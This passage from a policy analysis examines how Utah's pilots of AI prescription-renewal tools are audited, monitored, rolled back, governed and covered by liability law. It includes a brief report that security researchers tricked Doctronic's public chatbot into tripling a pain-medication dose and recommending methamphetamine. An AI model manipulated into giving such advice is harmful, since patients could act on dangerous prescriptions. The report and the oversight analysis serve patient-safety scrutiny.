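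The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy specifies random sampling in its plan for Legion. Its agreement with Doctronic does not specify who picks the cases for the audit or how. The agreement adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but physicians have already seen those, and the dangerous cases are the ones the tool did not escalate.

### A control chart with twelve points

To tell a real decline from bad luck, factories and hospitals use control charts, which plot a figure over time against the range that chance would produce. Suppose the auditor rejected 3, 5, 4, 6, 2 and 4 decisions in the first six monthly samples of 100. The average is 4, and the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above it:

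4 + 3 × √(100 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 9.9

Ten or more rejections in a month would therefore be a signal. If nothing has changed, this happens in about 0.7% of months.

Suppose the company updates the software and the next six samples have 7, 8, 6, 9, 7 and 8 rejections. The average has nearly doubled, but no month reaches the limit of ten. Even if the true rate had doubled to 8%, each month would have only a 28% chance of reaching it. The programme therefore needs a second rule, based on runs of high months. If the true rate has not changed, the chance that five given consecutive months all have more than four rejections is about 0.7%, the same as the chance that a single month reaches ten, so the two signals are equally strong. Here, the second rule would be met in the fifth month after the update, when the tool has made 5,000 more decisions.

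The limit is also uncertain because the history is so short. With 24 rejections in 600 cases, the true starting rate could be from about 2.7% to 5.9%, so the number of rejections that triggers a signal could be between 8 and 13. The chart is useless for serious errors because nearly every month has none. Counting the audited cases between one serious error and the next works better. If the usual rate is 1 in 1,000, there is only a 5% chance that a second will follow within 50 cases, so two that close together deserve an investigation.

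Some measures, such as the escalation rate, cover every decision and don't need a physician. Doctronic's software escalated 28% of requests in its first five months. At 1,000 requests a month, chance would rarely move the number of escalations by more than about 43 in either direction, so a fall from 280 to 200 after an update would be obvious within the month. Programme staff would then know which cases to read to find out whether the tool had become better or less safe.

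### When earlier evidence expires

The cases that justified reducing review are evidence about one version of a tool, used on certain patients with certain records, and the tool, the patients or the records can change.

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the hospital's patient population so much that the software, though unchanged, kept sounding false alarms. Samuel Finlayson and his colleagues described the episode in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

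That fault was at least easy to notice. A refill tool could fail unnoticed if its connection to a records network lost some prescriptions. It would receive shorter medication lists, find fewer conflicts and escalate fewer cases. The auditors, reading the same short lists, would agree with it more often. Patients' health also changes while they use the tool. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists facts that a patient may not volunteer, including new chronic kidney disease, a recent pregnancy and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an SSRI. A patient on her third renewal has had longer to develop such a condition since a clinician last examined her, but a pilot's early evidence comes mostly from first renewals.

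New versions are a more obvious problem. In its proposal, part of its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and regular updates to its safety parameters. Learning from bad outcomes is a good idea, but each update makes the earlier cases less relevant to the current version. In slides for its medical board, the State of Utah lists checks for model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, only among its long-term ideas for regulation.

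Expanding the list of drugs, the "scope creep" that Mello warned about, can similarly mean that a new drug is judged on evidence about other drugs. If Doctronic added an injectable diabetes drug to a group that had already advanced based on evidence from metformin, the new drug could skip prospective review unless the state objected.

### Approving changes in advance

Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA together with its device, covering changes it intends to make after approval. According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should have three parts: a description of the changes; a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it against fixed pass marks and releasing it; and an assessment of the risks and benefits, including how several changes might interact. If a change passes the agreed tests, the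 manufacturer can release it without a new application. A change that fails the tests or falls outside the plan goes through the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.

For a refill tool, such a plan might let the company retrain the image reader on labels from new pharmacies, provided the retrained version read the drug and dose correctly on 99.5% of 2,000 labels it had never seen. The plan would not let the company add a new class of drug, though.

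The plan's advantage is that the company commits itself to a test before it knows the result. But the company usually runs the test itself, and often on stored data. The eye-screening software did ten points better on laboratory images than in clinics, so a good test result is a reason to begin a short supervised period rather than skip it. A workable rule would match the amount of renewed review to the change:

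| Change | Review it should trigger |
|---|---|
| New page layout or pharmacy address | None, only a log entry |
| Stricter hard stop, or a drug removed from the list | A test on past cases |
| Lower threshold, so that the tool approves more | Prospective review of the newly approved cases |
| New drug | Prospective review of that drug, with its own count |
| New source or format of records | A silent run, then prospective review for patients with those records |
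| New interview questions, retrained software or a new underlying model | A silent run beside the old version, then prospective review of every drug group |

The threshold row would apply if Doctronic tuned its software to escalate less. In about nine of every 100 requests, the software escalated and physicians considered the escalation unnecessary. If the new version approved those nine and treated the other 91 as before, only the nine would lack evidence, and physicians could review them without restarting review of the rest.

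The last row is the most burdensome, and companies will object to it with some reason. A company that updated its model every month and had to complete 250 supervised cases per drug group each time might never leave prospective review. It could save up its changes and release them twice a year, with an exception for urgent fixes that only make the tool more cautious. It could also run both versions' decision steps on the same 1,000 completed interviews and have physicians read only the cases where the decisions differ. If 30 differed, reading them would take two and a half hours. The old evidence would still apply reasonably well to the other 970, so a small number of differences would justify a shorter supervised period. This comparison doesn't work if the interview itself has changed.

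### Reports of harm

Audits mostly miss rare harms, so a programme also depends on people reporting them. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning about it. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, but doctors' private offices are exempt.

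Many device problems are never reported to the FDA. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of them. That figure predates the 1990 law that required hospitals to report, and there is no good current estimate. Late reports are easier to count than missing ones. Alexander Everhart and his colleagues found in the *BMJ* in 2025 that manufacturers had filed at least 14% of their reports late, and had filed 9% of all reports more than six months after learning of the event.

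The reports also rarely identify software as the problem. According to RBC's *Reuters описал опасности ИИ, помогающего хирургам при операциях*, a Russian summary of a Reuters investigation, the FDA received at least 1,400 reports about AI-enabled devices between 2021 and October 2025, and only 115 of them mentioned problems with software or algorithms. The others may include both hardware faults, such as a loose cable, and algorithm errors that nobody at the bedside could have suspected.

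Recalls are a firmer sign of trouble, since a company has usually found a defect before it issues one. In August 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. This suggests monitoring should be heaviest in the first year, although the count leaves out devices whose faults nobody noticed.

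European deadlines are shorter. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody died or unexpectedly became seriously worse, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Great Britain adopted the same deadlines in June 2025. Both the EU and Great Britain also require a report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, so manufacturers in effect have to keep something like a control chart. The EU's AI Act will also require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI, but this duty does not apply yet, and for medical devices it will cover only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

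### TruDi

TruDi is a navigation system that helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning, which, according to RBC, marks out the anatomy and calculates the shortest permitted path to the target. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the system's first three years or so, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

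Futurism's *Cut Carotids* notes that at least ten of these involved injured patients, and the injuries included a punctured skull base. Two people in Texas have sued, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use", according to Gizmodo's *The Last Person You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*. The company also said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

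Integra is right about the limits of what the reports can prove. Eight reports in three years and 100 in roughly four is a ninefold rise per year, but if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. Sinus surgery sometimes damages arteries or the skull base even without a navigation system. If that happened in 1 of every 1,000 operations, we would expect about ten injuries in 10,000 operations. Publicity about AI may also have made people more likely to report injuries. A report that TruDi was in the room also doesn't establish whether the AI features were on, whether the position on the screen was wrong, or whether the surgeon relied on it.

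The product may still be at fault. A ninefold rise is a good reason to investigate, and under-reporting means the true number of injuries may be higher than ten. To find out what happened, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version used in each, and a recording of the screen to compare with scans of the injury. Acclarent and the hospitals can collect these much more easily than the FDA can afterwards.

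A refill programme can avoid the same uncertainty with little extra work. It already has a count of the renewals it has approved, and Doctronic's contract requires a log of every decision. If the log also recorded the software version and exactly which records the tool received, an investigator could work out within hours whether spironolactone was missing from the list or the tool had failed to account for it.

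### Utah's return rule

A programme can't wait for proof of what caused an incident before it acts, and Utah's rule for returning to full review doesn't require that proof. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its FAQ that a company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous operation, and physicians return to reviewing every case.

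The office gives this rule in its answers about the acne and physical therapy pilots, but Doctronic's signed agreement sets no 24-hour deadline for reporting adverse outcomes and does not automatically return the tool to full review. The office can prescribe further safeguards or end the agreement at any time. Without an automatic rule, though, somebody there would have to decide to act, probably on incomplete information and against the company's wishes.

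Suppose the 24-hour rule is in force and the lisinopril patient goes into hospital with a dangerous potassium level. The doctors who treat her may not know that software renewed her prescription, and they have no particular reason to call the company. If the company hears about it from the patient three weeks later, a 24-hour deadline that starts then saves very little time. Telephoning patients or linking the log to hospital records would speed up the pause more than a stricter deadline would.

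The rule also needs a definition of "severe adverse event", which the FAQ does not give. Many people on these drugs are old or ill. If 50 of every 1,000 patients went into hospital within three months for reasons unrelated to the tool, a programme of that size that paused for every admission would pause about every two days. Somebody therefore has to decide quickly whether the tool could plausibly have contributed, and the company has an interest in answering no. A clinician from outside the company could make that decision within a day, with instructions to pause when in doubt.

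Pausing the tool stops new orders but doesn't affect those it has already approved. If a tool approves 1,000 renewals a month for 90 days each, about 3,000 patients are taking tablets it approved at any given time. The return to full review should therefore include searching the log for everyone with the same combination of drugs and calling each of them. The FAQ doesn't mention this step, though it is probably the most useful one to take on the first day.

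A programme should also return to full review for less dramatic reasons, such as a signal on the control chart or a missed hard stop that hurt nobody. *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's list of questions for applicants, requires companies to outline a "protocol for phase rollback" in case performance declines or patients come to harm, but it has no question about how the tool would restart. The state also expects quarterly public reports to include the date of each advance to a new phase, but it does not mention the date of a return to an earlier one, which the office could easily add.

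### What should allow a restart

If the investigation shows that the renewal was correct and the patient would have become ill anyway, the tool can restart as soon as the outside clinician confirms this. A long pause after a false alarm would discourage people from reporting.

If the tool was at fault, the company will fix it and ask to resume. Another 250 or 1,000 ordinary cases would be a poor test of the fix. If 2% of patients take both lisinopril and spironolactone, 1,000 renewals include only 20 such patients, and after 20 cases without an error the tool could still be missing the problem in up to 14% of them. The company should instead test the fix on hundreds of scripted cases in which the second drug is missing from the record, misspelled or mentioned only in passing. Physicians should then review real cases in the usual way, mainly to check that the fix has not broken something else.

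The programme also has to ask why the fault got through the first time. If the team had never thought about hospital prescriptions missing from the records network, other gaps of the same kind probably exist, and the count for every affected drug group should start again. If nobody can find the cause, then as a hospital manager I would not be comfortable with a restart because time has passed.

A month without reported problems is weak evidence about a fault that appears only in certain patients. It is safer to have physicians keep reviewing the tool's decisions about the affected drugs before they take effect, and to let the tool resume acting without that review only where the fault could not affect its decisions.

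### Enough reviewers

Going back to full review takes physicians, and the more successful the tool has been, the more it takes. At five minutes a case:

| Renewals per month | 10% audit | Full review | Extra full-time physicians needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 83 hours | About half |
| 10,000 | 83 hours | 833 hours | About 5 |
| 100,000 | 833 hours | 8,333 hours | About 47 |

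Doctronic could probably handle the workload in the second row. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company claimed more than 100 physicians in Utah, and if each gave one eight-hour day a month, they could review about 9,600 renewals a month. But those physicians also see patients by video, and according to the same proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. That shortage, which is the justification for using the tool, also makes it hard to stop using it.

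Legion would have more trouble, because most of the state's counties also lack mental health providers. Its agreement allows 24 business hours for an urgent review to reach a provider's queue, TechRepublic reports. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, or up to five calendar days over a weekend. This is the target for normal operation, before any surge.

A programme that can't review everything at once needs an order of priority. Physicians could review prescriptions for anticoagulants and heart drugs first and leave hay fever tablets until later. Pharmacists' 30-day emergency refills would keep most people supplied while they wait. The company could also pay physicians to be on call, and practise returning to full review for one day every quarter to see how long the queue gets. If a practice day fails, the company has too few reviewers and should take on no more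 patients until it has hired more.

### Whether the reviewers keep the skill

Physicians who have relied on a tool for a year may also be worse at doing the job without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

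The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully or seen lower-risk patients. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. A stronger study would follow similar centres without AI over the same months, or test the same doctors on recorded procedures before and after they started using AI.

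Some loss of skill is still plausible. In an eye-tracking experiment published by a German group in 2022, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when a polyp detector was running. A habit like that could persist when the detector is off.

Airline pilots may be a closer comparison for refill reviewers. In 2014 Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, even though they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a physician who has spent a year auditing renewals will still know that spironolactone raises potassium, but she may be slower to ask whether the medication list is complete.

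Auditing 100 finished decisions a month does not exercise that skill much, because the tool has already chosen the questions and gathered the answers. A programme could have each reviewer handle a few requests a month from start to finish, including the conversation with the patient. It could also compare the share of planted errors she catches with the share she caught before the tool took over. Ten requests a month at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours.

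## Who decides that review may be reduced

In Utah, one state office decides whether a prescribing tool qualifies for lighter review, and the company that makes the tool supplies most of the evidence.

### One drug group, from data to approval

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must give its approval before Doctronic can send out heartburn prescriptions without a physician checking them first. Once 250 of these prescriptions have been filled, Doctronic sends the office figures on whether its physicians accepted or questioned each renewal and how risky the company rated the disagreements.

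| Who | Part in the decision | Can they stop the tool from advancing? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's physicians | Accept or question each renewal | Only by questioning enough renewals |
| Doctronic | Rates the disagreements and reports monthly | Yes, by not asking to advance |
| AI policy office | Audits the company and approves the change | Yes |
| Division of Professional Licensing | Signs the original agreement | Unclear |
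| Outside clinical reviewers | Comment on proposals before the state signs | No |
| Third-party evaluators | Vet new proposals | No |
| Medical Licensing Board | Advises | No |

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to audit every company regularly and allows it to end an agreement at any time, for any reason. The office also promises to verify the key figures reported to it, starting with safety. Its director, Zach Boyd, described the monthly reports more casually in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, saying that companies "just submit to us" things like patient numbers and any outcomes they have observed.

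The Division of Professional Licensing has a clear veto at the start, because the office cannot grant an agreement unless the head of the agency that regulates the work also signs. The office's FAQ mentions only the office's own approval for leaving the first phase. The division's signature is also a limited outside check, because both bodies belong to the Department of Commerce, whose head, Margaret Busse, appoints the office's director.

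Outside clinicians review each proposal before the state signs, and most companies have to revise theirs several times. The office chooses to seek this review, since the statute says only that it "may" consult outside experts. The new third-party evaluators will add a technical review. Mark Sendak, who runs Vega Health, one of the evaluators, told FOX 13 that they will assess a product's expected benefit, how it could fail and what evidence could change the decision. The state still makes the final decision on whether to admit a company.

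### The medical board's letter

The Utah Medical Licensing Board had no part in approving Doctronic's pilot. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it complained that it heard of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every refill needs a new judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all proposals in advance, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

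An announcement by security researchers about a month earlier probably added to the alarm. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), they had tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, but Utah's refill tool has some separate safeguards.

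The state replied the next day and refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician was still approving every refill. The Utah Department of Commerce added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, and that the board's role was advisory. A footnote objected that the board should have produced its letter in a public meeting. The reply also pointed out that Boyd had explained the safeguards to the board in March. However, the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that meeting list only six of the 14 members as present. (The list may be incomplete, because the minutes also record a motion by a member marked absent.)

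Eleven members signed the letter, all of them physicians or physician assistants. The other three, a physician and the board's two public members, did not. The Utah Medical Board's minutes show that the board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting in May, which resolved the issue raised in the footnote. Both public members attended and explained why they had not signed, but the minutes do not include their reasons.

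The state had a good case against suspension. Stopping the pilot in April would have prevented little harm and ended the collection of data the board itself needed to judge the tool. The legislature had created the office to run tests of this kind. One reason not to give the board a veto is that most of its members belong to the professions whose work the software would do. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, drove non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law.

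But in its reply the state defended the first phase, and the purpose of the pilot is to move beyond that phase. The best evidence for the board's position is the handling of flecainide, which the board didn't mention in its letter. According to the May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Utah clinicians reviewed Doctronic's drug list before launch and had several drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on the list. The office proposed removing the drug only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had criticised the list in public. People the office had not picked as reviewers therefore raised a problem that its own process had let through. The state was probably right not to suspend the pilot, but the board was right that it should have seen the proposal first.

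Several things have changed since then:

- The board set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the office and sees proposals before approval.
- The office removed flecainide and butalbital from Doctronic's list.
- Nolla became the first company to meet the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

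The third change may matter most because it lets someone the company did not choose see the actual cases. It would matter even more at Doctronic, whose drug list includes anticoagulants, than at a company that prescribes acne creams.

The working group can still only advise, and one of the board's questions remains unanswered. The Utah Medical Board noted that in June James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". Busse told FOX 13 in October that the state doesn't yet know which clinical decisions AI should never make, though it will always want a human involved somewhere.

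### When the company marks its own tool

Doctronic's physicians presumably know that their company wants a high agreement rate. This can distort the figures even if everyone is honest, because many disagreements are judgement calls, such as whether an 11-month-old kidney test is recent enough. Legion's first test allows four disagreements in 250 requests. If a reviewer should record seven but decides three close calls in the tool's favour, a tool that should fail will pass.

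Company physicians also have a reason to be strict, because a physician's name and licence are attached to every order. That should make them careful about an order that could kill someone. It probably has much less effect on borderline cases, which are the ones likely to decide whether a tool passes.

The severity ratings have a similar weakness because Doctronic supplied them too, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges. Even with a published scale, someone has to decide where each case falls.

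An independent physician can correct much of this by judging the same requests without seeing the first answer. Reading all 250 of Legion's first-stage requests would take about 21 hours at five minutes each, which is little time for a decision that ends prior review of every later order. If Doctronic's nine drug classes each need 250 prescriptions, reading all 2,250 at the same rate would take about 190 hours, spread over the first phase.

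Checking a small sample is less useful. If the outside physician reads 50 of the renewals that company physicians accepted and agrees with every one, up to 6% of accepted renewals could still be wrong by the rule of three. Legion's pass mark is a disagreement rate below 2%, so this sample could not confirm that the tool had passed.

An evaluator can also compare the monthly report with the tool's log to see whether the company left out cases, counted some twice or changed the software partway through. This works best if the evaluator gets the log directly and the counting rules are fixed in advance. To find drugs that the tool never recorded, the evaluator also has to contact some patients or obtain their other records.

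The evaluators may also have conflicts of interest. Sendak sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, according to slides from the State of Utah, and addressed the medical board in June as an outside expert. The director of strategy at the Coalition for Health AI, another evaluator, is in the same group. An evaluator who helped to shape the programme has a reason to want it to succeed, though some overlap is hard to avoid because few people understand both clinical care and this kind of software. The state could limit the problem by assigning evaluators to companies, paying them from a common fund and publishing their reports in full.

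### Hospital committees

A hospital that adopts a tool usually has its own committee of clinicians, technical staff and lawyers to approve it. At the University of Michigan, such a committee decided to switch off the sepsis alarm in 2020. A hospital committee has some advantages over a state office, because it can see complete patient records, hears quickly from the staff who use the tool, and can stop the tool the same day. It usually has no product to sell, but it isn't neutral, because the hospital saves money when its physicians review less.

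Utah now has a version of this arrangement. FOX 13 reports that the state's agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health set general terms for data privacy and AI governance. Individual departments can then propose pilots, and the state has to approve each one. If the hospitals' own committees are strict, a tool will have to satisfy both the hospital and the state. Doctronic has no hospital to satisfy because it deals with patients directly.

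Two approvals are safer than one only if each body does its own checking. A hospital may assume that the state has examined the software, while the state assumes that the hospital knows its patients. The agreement for each pilot should therefore specify who rereads the cases and who can return the tool to full review.

### Products and practitioners

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, and the states regulate who may practise medicine. The division is fairly clear when software advises and a clinician decides. A tool that issues prescriptions by itself is a product doing a practitioner's job, so both the FDA and the states could claim authority over it.

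Utah relies on state authority over healthcare practice. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive that states play a major part in regulating healthcare through their scope-of-practice and professional practice laws. According to the office's FAQ, its agreements change only state rules and do not interfere with the FDA. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the result as a regulatory vacuum between the federal government and the states.

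The word "vacuum" may be too strong. A 2016 federal law exempts some advisory software from device regulation, but one condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A tool whose orders take effect before any clinician sees them can hardly meet that condition. Reducing review could therefore change a tool's federal status even if the software stays the same, and a state waiver would not settle that status.

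The two routes also require very different evidence. The maker of the retinal screening tool had to run a prospective trial before the FDA authorised it. Doctronic entered Utah with only its founders' telehealth study as evidence, and in return accepted a supervised period and a limit of one state and one year.

Federal law also requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", which may be one reason Utah keeps a physician's name on every order. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the product. Requiring both makes sense because the FDA could demand one good trial, which no single state is likely to organise. Each state could then decide where to use the product and how to supervise it.

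For now, most of the pressure is for faster approval. The Spokesman-Review reports that federal officials are discussing a pathway for independent AI doctors and that the Cicero Institute, a think tank, is promoting a bill that would let other states run pilots like Utah's. Joe Lonsdale, the investor behind the institute, is also a main funder of Certuma, which hopes to sell the first FDA-approved AI physician. Slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) mention a national coalition preparing similar bills for 2027 and warn that proposals in Washington, DC would restrict the states' power to regulate AI. Medical boards get their authority from state law, so such a restriction could weaken both them and Utah's AI office.

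### Learner plates

*Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (Yesil, 2026) describes a UK commission's September 2026 proposal for regulating medical AI. A tool would first get a provisional authorisation, much as a learner driver does, and have to prove its safety in real clinics under strict limits. Monitoring would then continue for as long as the tool was in use.

The comparison with driving is most useful for the question of who decides. A British learner pays an instructor, but a government examiner decides whether she passes. In Utah's refill pilots, the company's physicians both supervise the tool and assess its performance, and the state mostly reads their assessments. The comparison works less well after the test, because a company can replace the model behind its tool overnight and nothing similar happens to a new driver. This is a good reason for the commission to want permanent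 monitoring.

Yesil's main objection is that this moves much of the work from developers to hospitals, which are short of staff and often have old computer systems. He fears that without dedicated funding, useful tools will be stuck with provisional status. If a hospital ran 20 tools that each made 1,000 decisions a month, auditing 10% of those decisions at five minutes each would require about one full-time doctor. Developers could pay for the audits through a fee, as long as they did not choose the auditor.

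Israel has also opened a regulatory sandbox for healthcare AI. Sandle (2026), in *Healthcare AI sandbox points to the next regulatory test*, considers it an important test case and argues that the public will trust the technology only with transparent evidence, robust oversight and clear accountability. Other countries will learn most from the scheme if Israel also publishes the cases where it refuses to let a tool advance.

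### A licence for software

Eric Bressman and his colleagues argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* for licensing AI roughly as states license clinicians. They said the FDA's device rules suit software with one narrow purpose, whereas a general medical chatbot has too many uses to test one at a time. Under a licensing scheme, the tool would pass an initial assessment, operate under supervision and then work within a defined scope. A regulator could restrict or withdraw its licence.

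Utah included a similar model among the long-term ideas it showed the medical board. The FDA would evaluate the tool's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would handle enforcement afterwards. A practical advantage is that licensing would put the tool under the same body as physicians. At present, patients take complaints about physicians to the division, but general concerns about a pilot to the office that set it up.

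The objections are serious, though. Losing a licence can end a physician's career, but a company can withdraw the product and apply again with another, unless the penalty also applies to the company. A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a popular tool, because doing so could leave many thousands of people without refills on the same day, whereas suspending a physician affects only her own patients. A licence would also have to cover a particular version of the software, or it would soon apply to software that nobody had examined.

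Exams are a weak test of whether a tool can practise. The Spokesman-Review notes that AI systems have passed medical licensing exams, but in an Oxford study where about 1,200 volunteers posed as patients, the conversations led to the right condition only 34% of the time. The study used older models, and current ones may well do better, but an exam wouldn't show whether they do, because its questions already contain the facts that a clinician has to get from the patient. Most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised residency, which again raises the question of who assesses it.

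Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference. Such a rule keeps a person accountable but doesn't determine how many of the tool's decisions that person must check. The Federation of State Medical Boards told Utah's board in June that its guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and that it had written no guidance for autonomous use. In July, Public Citizen (2026) and other groups told the federation in writing that prescription renewals are not a low-risk task and that human review in pilots of this kind becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

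The American Medical Association opposes letting AI practise medicine by itself. In comments quoted by HealthDay, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that any tool that does so should be required to meet very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he doesn't think AI can meet them. The association has an interest in the answer because it represents physicians, who stand to lose work to these tools. The companies that say the opposite also have an interest. A trial can test whether a particular tool meets a high standard, provided that neither the association nor the companies run it.

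## Who is responsible when a supervised tool harms a patient

Suppose the software approves the lisinopril renewal even though spironolactone is on the patient's medication list and nobody has tested her potassium. Five days later her heart stops, and paramedics restart it, but she has permanent brain damage. Her family can sue on her behalf, and their chances against each defendant depend on which stage of supervision the software was in.

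In a negligence claim, the family must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and so caused her injury. In a product liability claim, they must show that a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury. They don't always have to prove that the maker was careless, although many American courts require similar proof when the alleged defect is in the design.

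The table gives a rough estimate of how strong each claim would be in an American court.

| Claim against | Physician approved it first | Review due on day seven | Nobody ever reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless she approved a bad protocol or ignored warnings |
| The company, for its physician's mistake | Strong if it employs her | Weak | Weak |
| The company, for its software and review schedule | Moderate, since it will blame the physician | Fairly strong | Fairly strong, but on untested law |
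| A hospital or clinic that deployed the tool | Strong if it employs the physician | Moderate | Moderate |

The doctor who started the spironolactone a month earlier and ordered no blood test is also a defendant at every stage. That doctor may well deserve more blame than anyone who handled the refill.

### A physician approved it beforehand

The physician who approved the renewal probably owed the patient a duty of care because she authorised the treatment, even though they never met. The breach also looks clear, because the list showed both drugs and a careful physician would have asked for a potassium result. The software's recommendation to approve is a weak defence, since her job was to check the software. Automation bias may have contributed to her mistake, but that doesn't excuse it.

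Both sides could cite official support for their view of how much checking a refill needs. The family's lawyer could quote the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The defence could cite the state's observation that many clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review. It could also cite Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026), which describes a pilot with full physician review as already operating "at the standard of care". None of these statements binds a court, which would rely mainly on expert witnesses. The physician would probably lose, because the danger of this combination is well known.

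On causation, the defence might argue that the patient still had a week's worth of old tablets, so refusing the new supply would not have stopped her from taking them. That is a reasonable answer to a claim about the new supply, but the physician should also have ordered a blood test, which could have revealed the danger within a day or so.

If the company employs the physician, it has to pay for her negligence under the ordinary rule about employees. This is less certain for contractors, and Doctronic's agreement covers both employed and contracted clinicians. The company may also have been negligent itself, for example if it expected her to clear a case every 20 seconds.

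The product claim would be that the software lacked a hard stop for two drugs that are both on its list. Such a rule is cheap and easy to write, so its absence is hard to defend. The company would reply that the physician was the final safeguard. Courts often accept a similar argument from drug manufacturers, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor (the "learned intermediary" rule). But that rule concerns warnings rather than bad design, and any company that builds a review queue should expect reviewers to miss things.

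Doctronic deals with patients directly, so there may be no separate clinic to sue. If a hospital had deployed the tool, the family could also claim that the hospital was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring it. That claim would be strong if, for instance, the hospital knew that the tool was not receiving some outside prescriptions.

### Review was due on day seven

Suppose the tool's order goes straight to the pharmacy, a physician is due to review it on day seven, and the patient collapses on day five. The physician cannot have caused the collapse by failing to notice the error, because her review was not yet due. If she had reviewed the case on day three and missed the error, there would be a claim against her, because she had two days to call the patient.

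The family's better claim is against whoever decided that review could wait a week. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that review in the second phase must come "soon after" the prescription, but Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline. The family could argue that the company knew potassium levels can become dangerous within days and should have reviewed prescriptions for these drugs daily. The company would answer that the state had agreed to its plan. Following a regulator's terms helps a defendant, but it does not usually prove that the defendant took enough care.

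Under the Utah Code, the state is not responsible for claims arising from a company's participation in the programme. In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic also promised to hold the office and the licensing division harmless from any losses.

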